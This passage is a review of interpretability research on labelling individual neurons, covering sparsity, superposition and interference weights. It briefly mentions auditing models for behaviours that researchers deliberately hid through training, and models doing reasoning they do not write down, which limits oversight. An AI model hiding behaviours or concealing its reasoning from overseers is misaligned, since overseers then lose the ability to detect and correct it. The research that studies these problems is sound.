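Shone and Dunlap address two other objections to labelling neurons. The first is that representations change from layer to layer, so a label in layer 10 might mean nothing in layer 20. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. This was true in their experiments, where they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact,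 so labelling each of them would help to explain how the model recalls it, although the fact itself would not be the right label for any single neuron.

In the second post, Shone and Dunlap tried using labelled neurons for safety work. They chose neurons from their top passages, automated descriptions and lens readouts, without training anything on labelled examples:

| Use | Compared with | Result |
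|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword or similarity search | Neurons generally do better |
| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Neurons usually do less well |
| Steering behaviour | Trained steering methods | About equal |

The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. These are useful tests of the labels, because neurons chosen by description should not beat a keyword search if the descriptions were mostly wrong. The shortfall against trained classifiers is harder to interpret, because a classifier can combine many units and adjust their weights to the test's exact definition of harm. It would probably win even if every neuron had a perfect label.

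### More neurons per token in larger models

The paper by Tigges and colleagues takes its sparsity figures from a single model. The 23 models that inneratom-ai tested, 17 of them ordinary dense models and six of them mixtures of experts, show how the figures change with size under the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In all four dense families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

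| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold and the share that the model needs falls by less than half, so the number needed still rises steeply. To account for everything the largest model does on one token, someone would have to read 286,000 labels.

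This count covers everything that goes into predicting the next word, while the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed cover only the choice between "is" and "are". Most of what the model computes about the sentence doesn't affect that choice. Arora and colleagues also replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages, which disrupts the model less than setting them to zero. Neither count shows whether individual neurons have simple meanings. If 286,000 active neurons all had clear labels, the problem would be how to summarise them.

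inneratom-ai has two further criticisms that bear on labels more directly. Mixture-of-experts models like the one Tigges and colleagues studied have a shared expert, a block that processes every token, and the 92.2% cut left it alone. Counting the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss.

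The other criticism is that the router, which decides which expert processes each token, can make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives mostly place names, some of its neurons will activate most strongly on place names even if they aren't selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and neurons looked almost as selective on those, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the grouping of tokens. The test has not yet covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on the token's identity, so the criticism may not apply there. Researchers can address the problem by running a neuron's weights on tokens that the router would have sent to other experts.

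### Where the superposition might be

*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that both sides may be partly right, because networks compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The sizes in Llama-3.1-8B make this plausible. Its 458,752 neurons all write to a residual stream with 4,096 entries, so the vectors they write must overlap there, regardless of what the neurons represent.

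Linsefors gives three more reasons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Also, VPD, a method that splits a network's weights into simpler parts, found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. It should have found more parts than neurons if the network packed extra features into its neurons. The argument is mostly theoretical and is about networks near full capacity.

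If it is correct, there is less reason to train an SAE to untangle neurons, though there is still reason to train one on the residual stream. Even then, some neurons might need more than one label. Bricken and colleagues described a network with a single neuron that performs best when the neuron fires for both A and B, so the neuron is mixed even though the network has no superposition.

Not everyone at Anthropic shares the new optimism about neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context. They also describe a problem that even perfect features would not solve. Suppose a neuron for Colorado writes the vector (0.6, 0.8), and a later neuron for recipes reads the residual stream with the weights (0, 1). The dot product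 is 0.8, which looks like a strong connection, but the network never uses it if the two neurons never fire on the same text. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or harm it.

Labelled neurons have the same problem, because they pass information through the same crowded residual stream. Even if every part had a correct label, we couldn't read the network like a program, because many of the connections between parts would be misleading. Arora and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues largely avoid this by tracing connections on actual texts, but their explanations then cover only those texts.

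### What counts as one job

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, tools and standards of success, so comparing them doesn't show how much neurons have improved. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with a single function depends on the threshold for weak activations, the layer, and what the researcher counts as one thing. Looking only at strong activations in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

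Whether a neuron counts as having one job can depend on how a researcher words the theme and what counts as a firing. In an invented example, a neuron fires 1,000 times, 900 of them on Colorado, 60 on Denver's sports teams and 40 on tornadoes. A researcher says that a neuron has one job if at least 95% of its firings share a theme. This neuron fails at 90% if the theme is "Colorado", but passes at 96% if it is "Colorado and things in it". If the tornado firings are all weak, raising the threshold for what counts as a firing removes them, and the second figure becomes 100%.

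Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the share that have one job. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one job in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). Even these neurons may need two labels, one for each pole.

The "diy" neuron is a harder case. "Diy" shares its spelling with other words containing "iy" and its meaning with "do it yourself", but those other words have nothing in common with "do it yourself". Cammarata would count this as one job with offshoots, while a stricter researcher would count two, even if they agreed on every activation. Accepting such chains too readily is risky, because almost any two things can be linked in enough steps. "Colorado" and "tornado" share an ending, but that alone doesn't show that a neuron's response to one grew out of its response to the other.

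For a label, listing what the neuron responds to matters more than counting how many functions it has. "Do-it-yourself projects" would be a bad label for the "diy" neuron, even if its history is as Cammarata describes, because it would not predict that the neuron also fires on "iy". Cammarata found the opposite mistake with the Titanic neuron. A tool reported unrelated functions for it, but in many of those cases the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it examined only the text before the activation.

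Learned directions have these problems too. Depending on the size of the dictionary, one latent or three may cover the same pattern, and Hewitt built a single direction with four different effects. The choice between neurons and directions is therefore practical. On current evidence, a researcher doesn't have to train a dictionary before labelling anything in a language model. It makes sense to look first for a neuron that passes the tests, and to turn to a direction if the concept is spread over several neurons or if the best neuron also fires for something else.

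### Moving away from full decomposition

While this dispute went on, two of the largest interpretability teams were giving less priority to labelling every part of a network. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, after a year of moving from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems where it could measure success. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these work together. It now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

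One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more of what it does. Researchers also need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents, which often requires knowing what was going on inside the model at the time.

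For either purpose, an investigator needs only a few units that reliably indicate a particular kind of behaviour, not a label for every neuron. When a behaviour has plenty of labelled examples, the comparisons by Shone and Dunlap favour a trained classifier. Labelled neurons are more useful when a model does something new and there are no examples to train on.
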